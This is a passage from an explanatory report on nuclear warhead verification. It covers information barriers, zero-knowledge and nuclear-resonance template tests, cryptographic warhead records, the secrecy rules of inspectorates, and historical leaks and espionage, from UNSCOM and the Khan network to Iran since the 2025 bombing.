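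Neither the AVNG nor the UK-Norway barrier has entered routine treaty use. American and British scientists developed another barrier, based on neutron measurements, for a 2011 exercise and tested a modified version in 2013 and 2014. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a system for "potential treaty use". Nicholas's (2023) retrospective on the Initiative reports that the United States is still funding verification technology for future agreements. New START inspectors used radiation detectors only for the simpler task of confirming that an object was not a warhead.

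## Comparing secret objects without recording them

An information barrier still has to measure the secret, so both sides need to trust its electronics, and modern chips make that difficult. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a barrier is likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

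*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a test in which no instrument records the secret. Inspectors could then see all the data, and the machine would hold nothing sensitive.

They also wanted to compare warheads with a template instead of checking a few attributes, because a fake would find it much harder to match a genuine warhead in detail than to meet a few known thresholds. But a detailed measurement of a warhead is far more sensitive than a mass threshold, so a template test needs better protection.

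The idea came from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser and colleagues illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both buckets, he can be fairly confident that the bags matched, because he had only a one in ten chance of leaving a single rigged pair unchecked. He still can't work out how many marbles came from the bags.

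### Preloading the detectors

The three researchers developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of fast neutrons passes through an object and reaches an array of detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the pattern of counts forms an image, much like an X-ray. An image of a warhead would be highly classified.

To avoid recording the image, the host preloads each detector with the image's complement. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, but only 400 behind a certain part of the template. The host preloads that detector with 600 counts. After exposure with an identical warhead in place, it shows about 1,000, and so does every other detector. The inspector sees the same uniform result as with an empty beam.

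The detectors work without electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Bubbles from the inspection add to those from the preload. Pressurizing the gel turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the detector can be reused.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection could work:

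1. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses some for the inspection and can take the others home to test.
2. In private, the host preloads a set of detectors for each object, at each angle and neutron energy that the inspector might ask for.
3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the corresponding sets.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. One of the objects is the template.
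5. The two sides expose the objects to the beam, check that it delivers the agreed number of neutrons, and count the bubbles.
6. The inspector picks some detectors to reset and expose again, to make sure that they work.

The host also has to keep the random noise in the neutron counts from revealing the object. If the preload in the example were exactly 600 every time, only the other 400 counts would fluctuate, and over many repetitions the size of the fluctuations would reveal the 400. The host therefore makes the preload with a real neutron beam, which adds its own noise. Counts like these follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. The final count thus has a mean and variance of 1,000 whatever the object looks like. An inspector could generate such numbers on a computer without visiting the site, and so learns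 nothing about the warhead from them.

### How often a cheat would get through

A fake warhead measured with a genuine preload should give an uneven result. A dishonest host would therefore prepare preloads that match its fakes and hope the inspector pairs each fake with a matching preload.

Let n be the number of objects, including the template, and let β be the highest chance that a mismatched pair passes anyway. Suppose the host replaces everything except the template with identical fakes. It prepares n − 1 fake preloads and one genuine one. Every pair matches only if the inspector happens to give the genuine preload to the template, which has a probability of 1/n. In all other cases, with a total probability of 1 − 1/n, there is a mismatch, and the host escapes with a probability of at most β. Its overall chance of escaping is therefore at most:

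1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.19.

The bound is the same for a host that submits only one fake. Anything in between is riskier for the host. With five fakes among ten objects, only one of the 252 ways to assign the fake preloads is right, so the bound falls to about 0.104. A host willing to take the risk might as well replace all nine.

Philippe and colleagues think a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection may be low enough to deter cheating. Inspectors can reduce it to at most 3.6 per cent with two rounds of testing and 0.7 per cent with three, using fresh preloads and a new random choice each time. The chance falls more slowly if the inspector compares the template with only one other object, because the host then has at least an even chance of escaping detection in each round. For that case, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence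 at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

### Testing the idea on metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under a hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind the cubes. For each arrangement, the team added up ten exposures of about four minutes each. A genuine item should have produced about 1,191 bubbles in every detector.

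The team tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. For each, they calculated the probability that a genuine item would give a result at least as uneven as the one they saw.

| Arrangement under the hood | Probability if genuine |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Reversed from left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
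| One steel cube swapped for aluminium | 0.013 |

The detectors clearly exposed three of the four fakes. An inspector who tolerated a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also have rejected the fourth, the aluminium swap, but one who tolerated only 1 per cent would have accepted it. The team suggested repeating the test for differences this small.

The experiment was a successful trial of the measurement on simple objects. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every preload came from the reference pattern, so the experiment did not test what happens when a host prepares fake preloads and an inspector assigns them at random. The team also had to correct for small differences between detectors and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs.

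### A genuine template and an honest host

If the template were also fake, every object could match it and the host would pass every time. A panel from the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories made this its main criticism. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) observe in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the objects might be identical to an empty container. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a warhead that inspectors already trusted, which would have to be present at every test.

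The usual suggestion is to take the template warhead from a missile that the inspectors choose at random, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. Inspectors might still suspect that the host had planted a fake there, so the panel proposed choosing several warheads from a large missile force and checking that they match. From then on, inspectors would need an unbroken chain of custody, with seals and joint escorts, to be sure that nobody had swapped the template.

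The zero-knowledge property depends on the host's honesty. A host that submits a fake gets an uneven result, which may reveal something about the objects or the preload. Philippe and colleagues regard this as a possible deterrent to cheating. But an honest host can also leak information by mistake. If staff place a warhead slightly out of line, the edges of its parts will show up as detectors with too many or too few bubbles. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors will show only the preload, which is the complement of a classified image.

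Smaller errors could leak information even when every warhead passes. According to Marleau and colleagues, a misalignment too slight to fail any one test could become visible over many tests if inspectors kept the counts. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors after exposure so that nobody could tell where each had been, but did not know whether the spread of the counts might still reveal information.

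Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake, since a system that passes everything is useless. The panel thought that showing them a rejection would probably expose part of the preload. Repeating tests to make up for errors would be slow, because each test might take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that anyone would make many more than tens of measurements per object.

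The panel was more enthusiastic about letting the inspector choose at the last minute which detectors to use on which object. This could also strengthen other kinds of inspection, because it gives the host a reason to prepare everything honestly even when the inspector can't fully examine the equipment.

### Identifying isotopes with a secret foil

Fast neutrons show an object's shape well but distinguish isotopes poorly, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable grade undetected. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to solve this problem, starting with a proposal by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016).

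Their method uses high-energy photons. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own set of energies, so a beam that has passed through a warhead is weaker at the energies the warhead's isotopes absorb. The beam then strikes an encrypting foil, which contains some of the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining photons and emit new ones, which a shielded detector measures. The result depends on both the warhead and the foil. An inspector who measures the template and another warhead with the same foil can see whether they match, but can't easily tell how much of the signal is due to the warhead.

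Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested this in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, with plates of depleted uranium standing in for the warhead and lead for the fake. The signal differed from the genuine object's by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations when lead replaced all the uranium, and by 4.6 when it replaced half. A repeat measurement of a genuine object differed by 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 3.

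These measurements took about an hour per object, but the plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a far stronger beam and 30 detectors, could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per orientation. The hardest plutonium design they considered would take about five hours.

The team acknowledged that the method isn't zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the altered spectrum as well as the verdict. An isotope has several resonances, and each gives an equation relating the warhead to the foil. An inspector with enough equations might be able to solve them. To prevent this, the host could place plates of warhead material, again in secret amounts, beside the warhead. Even a perfect calculation would then give only the total for the warhead and plates together.

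Resonances also occur with slower neutrons. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a neutron system that hid the image with a carefully shaped mask, and said its protection amounted to a physical zero-knowledge proof. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) built a simpler version with a plain filter and a single detector, and did not claim zero knowledge.

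Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium isotopes, and each measurement took about five minutes. The system rejected objects with the wrong mixture of metals. It could not distinguish a box from a cylinder head-on, but it rejected the box when the team turned it 45 and 90 degrees. A genuine cylinder passed at all three angles.

Engel and Danagoulian required a new filter for each angle, so each new reading added an unknown. In their simulations, a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium meant the pit's mass could be anything from zero to more than a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The main practical drawback is that a warhead's explosive blocks most slow neutrons, so technicians would have to remove the pit before inspectors could measure it.

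In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues combined an encrypting foil with a new kind of information barrier. They built the electronics from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which each side could X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal. The inspector sees only the number of neutrons that arrive within two agreed periods, never a spectrum. One period corresponds to a uranium-235 resonance, and the other provides a baseline.

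The system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by a margin of six standard deviations. This was an easy comparison because the two materials are near opposite extremes of enrichment, and the team has not yet tested the circuit on objects of the wrong shape. Someone could also tamper with a part at the factory, but checking 500 visible parts is far easier than checking a modern chip. The team says no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another, so these methods have never been used with a real host.

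### Rebuilding an object from single numbers

The MIT methods rely on turning the object to catch fakes of the wrong shape. If the detector reports only one number each time, a single reading can't reveal the object's shape, but many readings together might.

The mathematics behind this is the single-pixel X-ray transform. A source at point r sends rays through an object, and one detector collects whatever gets through. The reading is:

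K(r) = the average, over all the rays, of exp(−A)

A is the total absorption along a ray. Because transmission falls exponentially with A, one reading doesn't determine even the total amount of material. For example, an object that lets through 90 per cent of the radiation along one ray and 30 per cent along another has the same average, 60 per cent, as an object that lets through 60 per cent along both. Yet the uneven object contains about 28 per cent more absorbing material.

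A complete set of readings, however, can come from only one object, according to a proof by Uhlmann cited in *Single pixel X-ray Transform and Related Inverse Problems* (Lai, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2021). The paper's method reconstructed low-density objects even with mild noise, but it could fail for dense ones, which let little radiation through.

Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, studied the problem under conditions closer to an inspection. Kemp co-invented the MIT method. They simulated a uniform ball and balls with two and three layers, loosely modelled on the nested layers of a warhead. They generated 1,030 readings for each ball from different source positions and added 1 per cent noise. A computer then searched for the object that best fitted the readings, favouring solutions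 with uniform layers and sharp edges.

It reconstructed all three, with errors that Fichtlscherer and colleagues attribute partly to the coarse grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. Their method copes better with noise and dense objects than the earlier one, but needs more computing. They also made the task easier by assuming that the object was perfectly symmetrical and that the inspector knew where its centre was. All cells at the same distance from the centre then have the same density, which cuts the number of unknowns from 8,000 to at most 136.

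The tests show that 1,030 readings can be enough to reveal an object's geometry, but they don't show that fewer would be safe. A smaller number might also have worked, since there were at least seven readings for every unknown. An inspector who already knew roughly how warheads are built might need fewer, and an irregular object would probably take more. Fichtlscherer and colleagues say that a very small set of readings can't reveal the geometry, but they don't give a threshold.

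A normal inspection would involve far fewer readings per warhead. Engel and Danagoulian cite earlier work that found readings from two or three random angles are enough to catch a fake of the wrong shape. But warheads of the same design are nearly identical, so an inspector could pool their readings. Three from each of 344 warheads would make 1,032. A treaty would need to limit the number of readings for each design as well as for each warhead, or stop inspectors from keeping the exact readings.

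It would also need rules about position. Turning a perfect sphere about its centre gives the same reading every time, so a spy would learn more by moving the source or the sphere. Honest inspectors also have a reason to ask for these moves. Engel and Danagoulian point out that a hollow sphere with the wrong radius but the right wall thickness could pass every rotation test, and that shifting it off centre would expose the fake. The readings that expose it would also help a spy reconstruct the secret object.

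None of this breaks the MIT system as designed, because Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated readings of the bare object. A real inspector would get readings altered by an encrypting foil of unknown composition. Using a new foil for every orientation should make it much harder to combine the readings. If the host reused one foil, a thousand readings might share just a few extra unknowns, and the protection could be much weaker. Until someone tests both cases, a host would be wise to limit the number of readings and change the foils.

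Repetition is less dangerous with the Princeton method, because a flat result carries no information however many times an inspector sees it. The risk to the host comes from the small errors the Sandia panel described.

### Proving that warhead records follow the rules

A template match shows that an object is genuine on the day of the test. Treaty partners would also want to know how many warheads the other side has and what happens to them between inspections. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a way to declare this information without immediately disclosing it.

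Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records covering events such as a move, a repair or dismantlement. After each event, the host sends the other side a cryptographic commitment to the new record, which hides the record's contents but prevents the host from changing them later. Each record also includes a code derived from the previous record, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the next one.

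Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows the treaty's rules. The proof can show, for example, that a journey took a permitted length of time, or that dismantlement took place at an approved site, without naming the site. At agreed intervals, the other side can pick some of the commitments and ask the host to reveal particular details. The mailbox scheme at enrichment plants likewise makes the operator commit itself before it knows what inspectors will check.

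The system combines an American and a Russian hash function (a formula that turns data into a short code), because neither country trusts the other's standard. In Perry and Zhukov's tests, a proof took about 33 minutes to generate and less than 25 milliseconds to check. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

Here too, repeated questions can reveal more than any one answer. If the host discloses that a warhead was under repair at a certain site and links this record to the previous one, the other side can work out where the warhead was before the repair. The parties would have to account for such deductions when agreeing how many questions to allow.

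The proofs also can't show that the records are true. A country could create a flawless passport for a warhead that doesn't exist, or never create one for a warhead it hid from the start. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep their own databases accurate, because a government that loses track of its warheads risks theft or unauthorised use. But a determined cheat could keep a false database alongside an accurate private one. They acknowledge that satellites and spies could expose a second database, and they present the system as an addition to physical inspections.

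## What inspectors take away, and the record of leaks

The methods for comparing warheads are designed to send inspectors home with nothing worth stealing. In ordinary inspections, they take home measurements, samples, notes and memories. Once that information reaches Vienna, the host has to rely on the inspectors' organisation to protect it.

### The IAEA's duty of secrecy

The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, already barred staff from revealing commercial or industrial secrets to anyone but the Director General and authorised colleagues. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass what it learns to "any State, organization or person" except the Board and staff who need it. The agency may give them only what safeguards require. It can publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

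Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol also requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. The regime must cover how staff handle confidential information, what their terms of employment require, and what happens when somebody breaks the rules or is accused of doing so. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

Under Article 14, the host must permit and protect free communication between inspectors and IAEA headquarters in Vienna, including automatic transmissions from cameras and instruments. This stops the host from censoring bad news, but also from reading every message to check for secrets. The article requires only that the arrangements take "due account" of sensitive design information.

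The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks, and the Director General can lift the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The duty of secrecy continues after an inspector leaves, but the agency then has little power to enforce it. Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned in June 1981, days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. He then told a US Senate committee that safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from secretly making plutonium there. Richter was warning about weak inspections, but a former inspector with worse motives would have been just as free to talk.

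### What the Board receives

The United States always holds a seat on the Board. A host that fears American bombing therefore can't keep the agency's findings from the American government, even if every inspector obeys the rules.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, shows how much detail the Board gets. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began in June 2025, and breaks most of that down by enrichment level. It names the declared facilities and identifies which ones the attacks affected. It also identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, and reports regular traffic at the entrance that the agency saw in commercial satellite images.

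None of this would help anyone build a centrifuge, but some of it could help a government decide what to bomb. The Board had asked for this kind of detail in November 2025, when it requested reports on the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's uranium, and on the country's stock of centrifuges.

The June report was marked "for official use only" until the Board released it six days later. Other reports have reached the public sooner. The Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), quoted a confidential report on Iran on 13 November, the day the agency circulated it to member states.

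Iran has complained for years about leaks of confidential IAEA reports. Its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action after Reuters reported from a confidential document that Iran planned to install three more cascades of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, Gharibabadi blamed the amount of detail in the reports and how the agency distributes them. He held the agency primarily responsible, although any delegation with a copy could have given it to a journalist. The agency could put less in its reports, but governments would then have less evidence of whether Iran was keeping its promises.

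### Protecting secrets in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed secrecy rules. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and visit commercial plants as well as military sites. Chemical companies helped shape the treaty because they worried about losing valuable recipes and processes.

The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to ask for as little information as it can and to classify what it receives by sensitivity. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about the state's sites. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If an employee leaks, the Director-General can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive immunity. A special commission considers disputes between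 a state and the organisation over breaches. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could not expect compensation from it if an employee leaked the details of a valuable process.

The convention also provides for challenge inspections, which go further than anything in the IAEA's ordinary work. Any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

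The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The host then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, though inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. That is much longer than the two hours allowed for a cascade hall, but the site may be a military base with no connection to chemical weapons, where nobody will have planned a route for inspectors.

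Once inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access, which lets it put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. If it restricts access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

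Chemical analysis, like measuring a warhead, can reveal more than inspectors need to know. Inspectors can bring a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its compounds, breaks each one into fragments, and identifies it by the pattern they form. A full analysis might expose a company's catalyst or an unpatented ingredient, so the software has a restricted mode, often called "blinded". This mode compares the patterns with an agreed library of chemicals relevant to the convention and shows inspectors only the matches.

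This is an information barrier for chemistry. Unlike the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium machines, such equipment has been used in real inspections. The restricted mode can't report a weapon that is missing from the library. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, were added to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals only in 2020, so a library based on the earlier lists would not have included them.

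No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has practised such inspections and carried out thousands of routine ones at chemical plants, but nobody knows how the 108-hour limit or the covers would work with a host that was hiding something. Governments may have held back because they feared a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

In 2019, internal OPCW documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public despite the organisation's secrecy agreements. The documents concerned a dispute over the findings. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality, though the inspectors' defenders regarded them as whistleblowers.

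Outsiders have also tried to get in. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in their car for hacking the organisation's wireless network.

### How the United States used the inspectors in Iraq

The best-documented misuse of international inspections was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and equipment.

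UNSCOM's job included some spying. Iraq was moving weapons documents and equipment to keep them from inspectors, and from about 1996 UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi communications to find out how. It needed help from American, British and Israeli intelligence to do this. The Iraqi security services hiding the documents also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help a government that wanted to overthrow him.

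In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own intelligence gathering. Unnamed officials acknowledged to the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The *Post* said that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the equipment, which had picked up Iraqi military communications.

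The American government publicly said it had supported UNSCOM's disarmament work and denied using the commission to undermine the Iraqi government. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other powers had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including on Saddam's movements.

The intelligence may have helped to choose bombing targets, but this is less certain. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors had left. Their targets included the security organisations UNSCOM had been studying. Scott Ritter, a former inspector who had led much of that work, was among those who saw a connection. The connection is plausible, but neither government has confirmed it, and both had other sources in Iraq.

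Iraq did not let the inspectors back for almost four years. The spying was not the only reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start and had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports appeared. But the reports made UNSCOM very hard to defend, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Hans Blix, who led it, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but get none in return.

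Those reforms dealt with inspectors who have two employers. They offered less protection against a device hidden in government-supplied equipment, because the inspectors carrying the equipment may not know about the device.

### Iran's accusations

Iranian officials and media have accused the IAEA of several different things, with different amounts of evidence.

In June 2025 Iran said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Sources quoted by the semi-official Fars news agency said the documents revealed "complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel" and that somebody had secretly passed Iran's confidential communications with the agency to Israel. But according to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, the documents published by then were mostly correspondence about a 2020 university panel discussion. Ynetnews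 is an Israeli outlet, but Iran could have rebutted this account by publishing one of the communications it said Israel had received.

After the attacks, Iran accused the agency of giving Israel information that helped it strike nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called the accusations "lies" in November 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. He said the sites and much of what happened inside them were well known.

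His answer is incomplete. An attacker would also like to know what each room holds, and inspectors know that better than the public does. Still, Israel had its own sources. Its intelligence service, Mossad, raided Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and the IAEA later received much of what it took. No public evidence shows that an inspector or agency official gave Israel information for choosing targets, but outsiders can't rule it out.

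Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi made a charge that does not depend on a leak, saying that Grossi had "directly facilitated" the bombing with a report of 31 May 2025. In Araghchi's view, the report obscured Iran's efforts to satisfy the agency (Naharnet carried the remarks). On 12 June the Board used the report to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. But reporting to the Board is the agency's job, and the timing doesn't show that Israel would have held back without that finding.

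The newspaper *Kayhan* claimed that documents showed Grossi was an Israeli spy and said he should be executed, according to NDTV's *France, Germany, And UK Condemn 'Threats' Against UN Nuclear Watchdog Head*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations denied that inspectors were in any danger.

Iran also objects to information the agency receives. In a note the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran complained that the May report relied on claims from Israel, which it accused of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists. The complaint is understandable, but an agency that ignored intelligence from hostile states would miss some secret sites, because few others have a reason to look for them. The agency's use of Israeli information is also not evidence that it sends information to Israel.

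In its May report, the IAEA cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said this had happened some years earlier, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Iran called the accusation "slanderous" and said the agency had offered no proof. If the agency is right, Iran may have learned what inspectors suspected before they asked, and could have prepared its answers.

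### Inspections in Iran since the bombing

The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August. In September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume.

In November 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had let inspectors into four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, including a research reactor. The inspectors did not get into the bombed plants. On 20 November the agency's Board adopted a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

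The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped work a second time. It inspected Bushehr in June and September. Grossi said in June that inspectors would return to Iran's other nuclear sites, but Iran replied that they would return only after a final deal with the United States, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*.

By November 2026 the agency had gone about 17 months without checking Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it normally aims to verify every month. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms when the war began, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. The estimated stock could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency also doesn't know exactly where Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant is, because the attacks began on the day its inspectors were due to visit.

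Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, though it said it would resume inspections once conditions allowed. It also wrote about the American reward for information on its nuclear programme, which the Associated Press put at up to $20 million, and asked the agency to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what it knew. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, had argued at the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

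Murphy reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Iran's security argument. The reward is far more than an inspector could expect to earn in a career, and the agency can't promise that nobody on its staff, and no official who reads its reports, will be tempted. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for a return. These might limit what inspectors record about a site's layout, but inspectors would still have to report how much uranium is there, which Iran may consider the most dangerous fact to reveal.

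### Centrifuge designs and the people who took them

People the host had employed committed the known thefts of centrifuge designs. In 1972, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. He had only a limited clearance, but in late 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant helping to translate secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch.

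A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and reported him. The Dutch moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan and did not come back. He took knowledge of the designs and of the companies that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

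Iran was one of the later customers of Khan's network. At Natanz, IAEA inspectors were protecting the secrecy of Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, which descends from one of the stolen designs.

German specialists sold centrifuge designs to Iraq in the late 1980s. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, had worked for a company that made centrifuge parts for Urenco's German partner. He supplied classified drawings and helped Iraq with rotors, and a German court convicted him of treason in 1999. International inspectors in Iraq helped uncover the sale. Insiders have also taken weapons secrets. In the 1990s, for example, a scientist at Los Alamos copied classified files onto portable tapes.

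There is no public, confirmed case of an IAEA inspector passing on centrifuge designs. That is some comfort to a host, but inspectors have had much less opportunity than employees. They don't need to see the inside of a rotor, they follow agreed routes with escorts, and a host can reject individual inspectors. Khan, by contrast, had the documents in front of him for 16 days. If inspectors have leaked less, the limits on their access may explain this better than their honesty or the agency's rules.

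A leak could also have gone unnoticed, since a copied design leaves nothing missing. Even a government that caught an inspector might keep quiet, to protect its source or to avoid showing a buyer that the information was genuine. The agency would also have reason to avoid publicity, because other hosts might then refuse inspectors.

Suppose, for illustration, that each leak had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. Five leaks would then all stay secret 59 per cent of the time, and 20 would all stay secret 12 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, so we can't infer from the clean record how many leaks there have been.

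Khan's case became widely known in 1979, when West German television reported on it more than three years after he left. By then Pakistan was building an enrichment plant and buying parts for it across Europe. If a government got a design from an inspector and used it only to improve machines it already had, investigators would have much less evidence to find.

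## Domestic oversight of classified weapons programmes

A government can let cleared domestic overseers see far more of a weapons programme than it would show an international inspector. But the department that runs the programme has ways to control these overseers, since it decides what to classify and who can enter its sites. It also often answers to the same president who appoints them.

### Rocky Flats

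For most of the Cold War, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors judged the safety of their own contractor-run weapons plants. The government kept independent overseers out to maximise production, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), and workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm.

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits for American warheads from the early 1950s. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. Much of it turned out to have come from a yard on the site where drums of contaminated oil had leaked for years. The scientists found the contamination without entering the plant, but by then it had spread to other people's land.

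On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. The FBI got in by arranging a meeting with the plant's managers, supposedly about a threat from environmental saboteurs. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including mishandling hazardous waste and polluting water, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The plea did not cover the most dramatic allegation behind the search, that the plant had secretly burned waste in an incinerator that was officially shut down. Grand jurors also wanted to charge individuals, some of them DOE employees, but prosecutors refused.

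DOE also acknowledged that about 28 kilograms of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Such a deposit can start an accidental chain reaction if too much gathers in one place.

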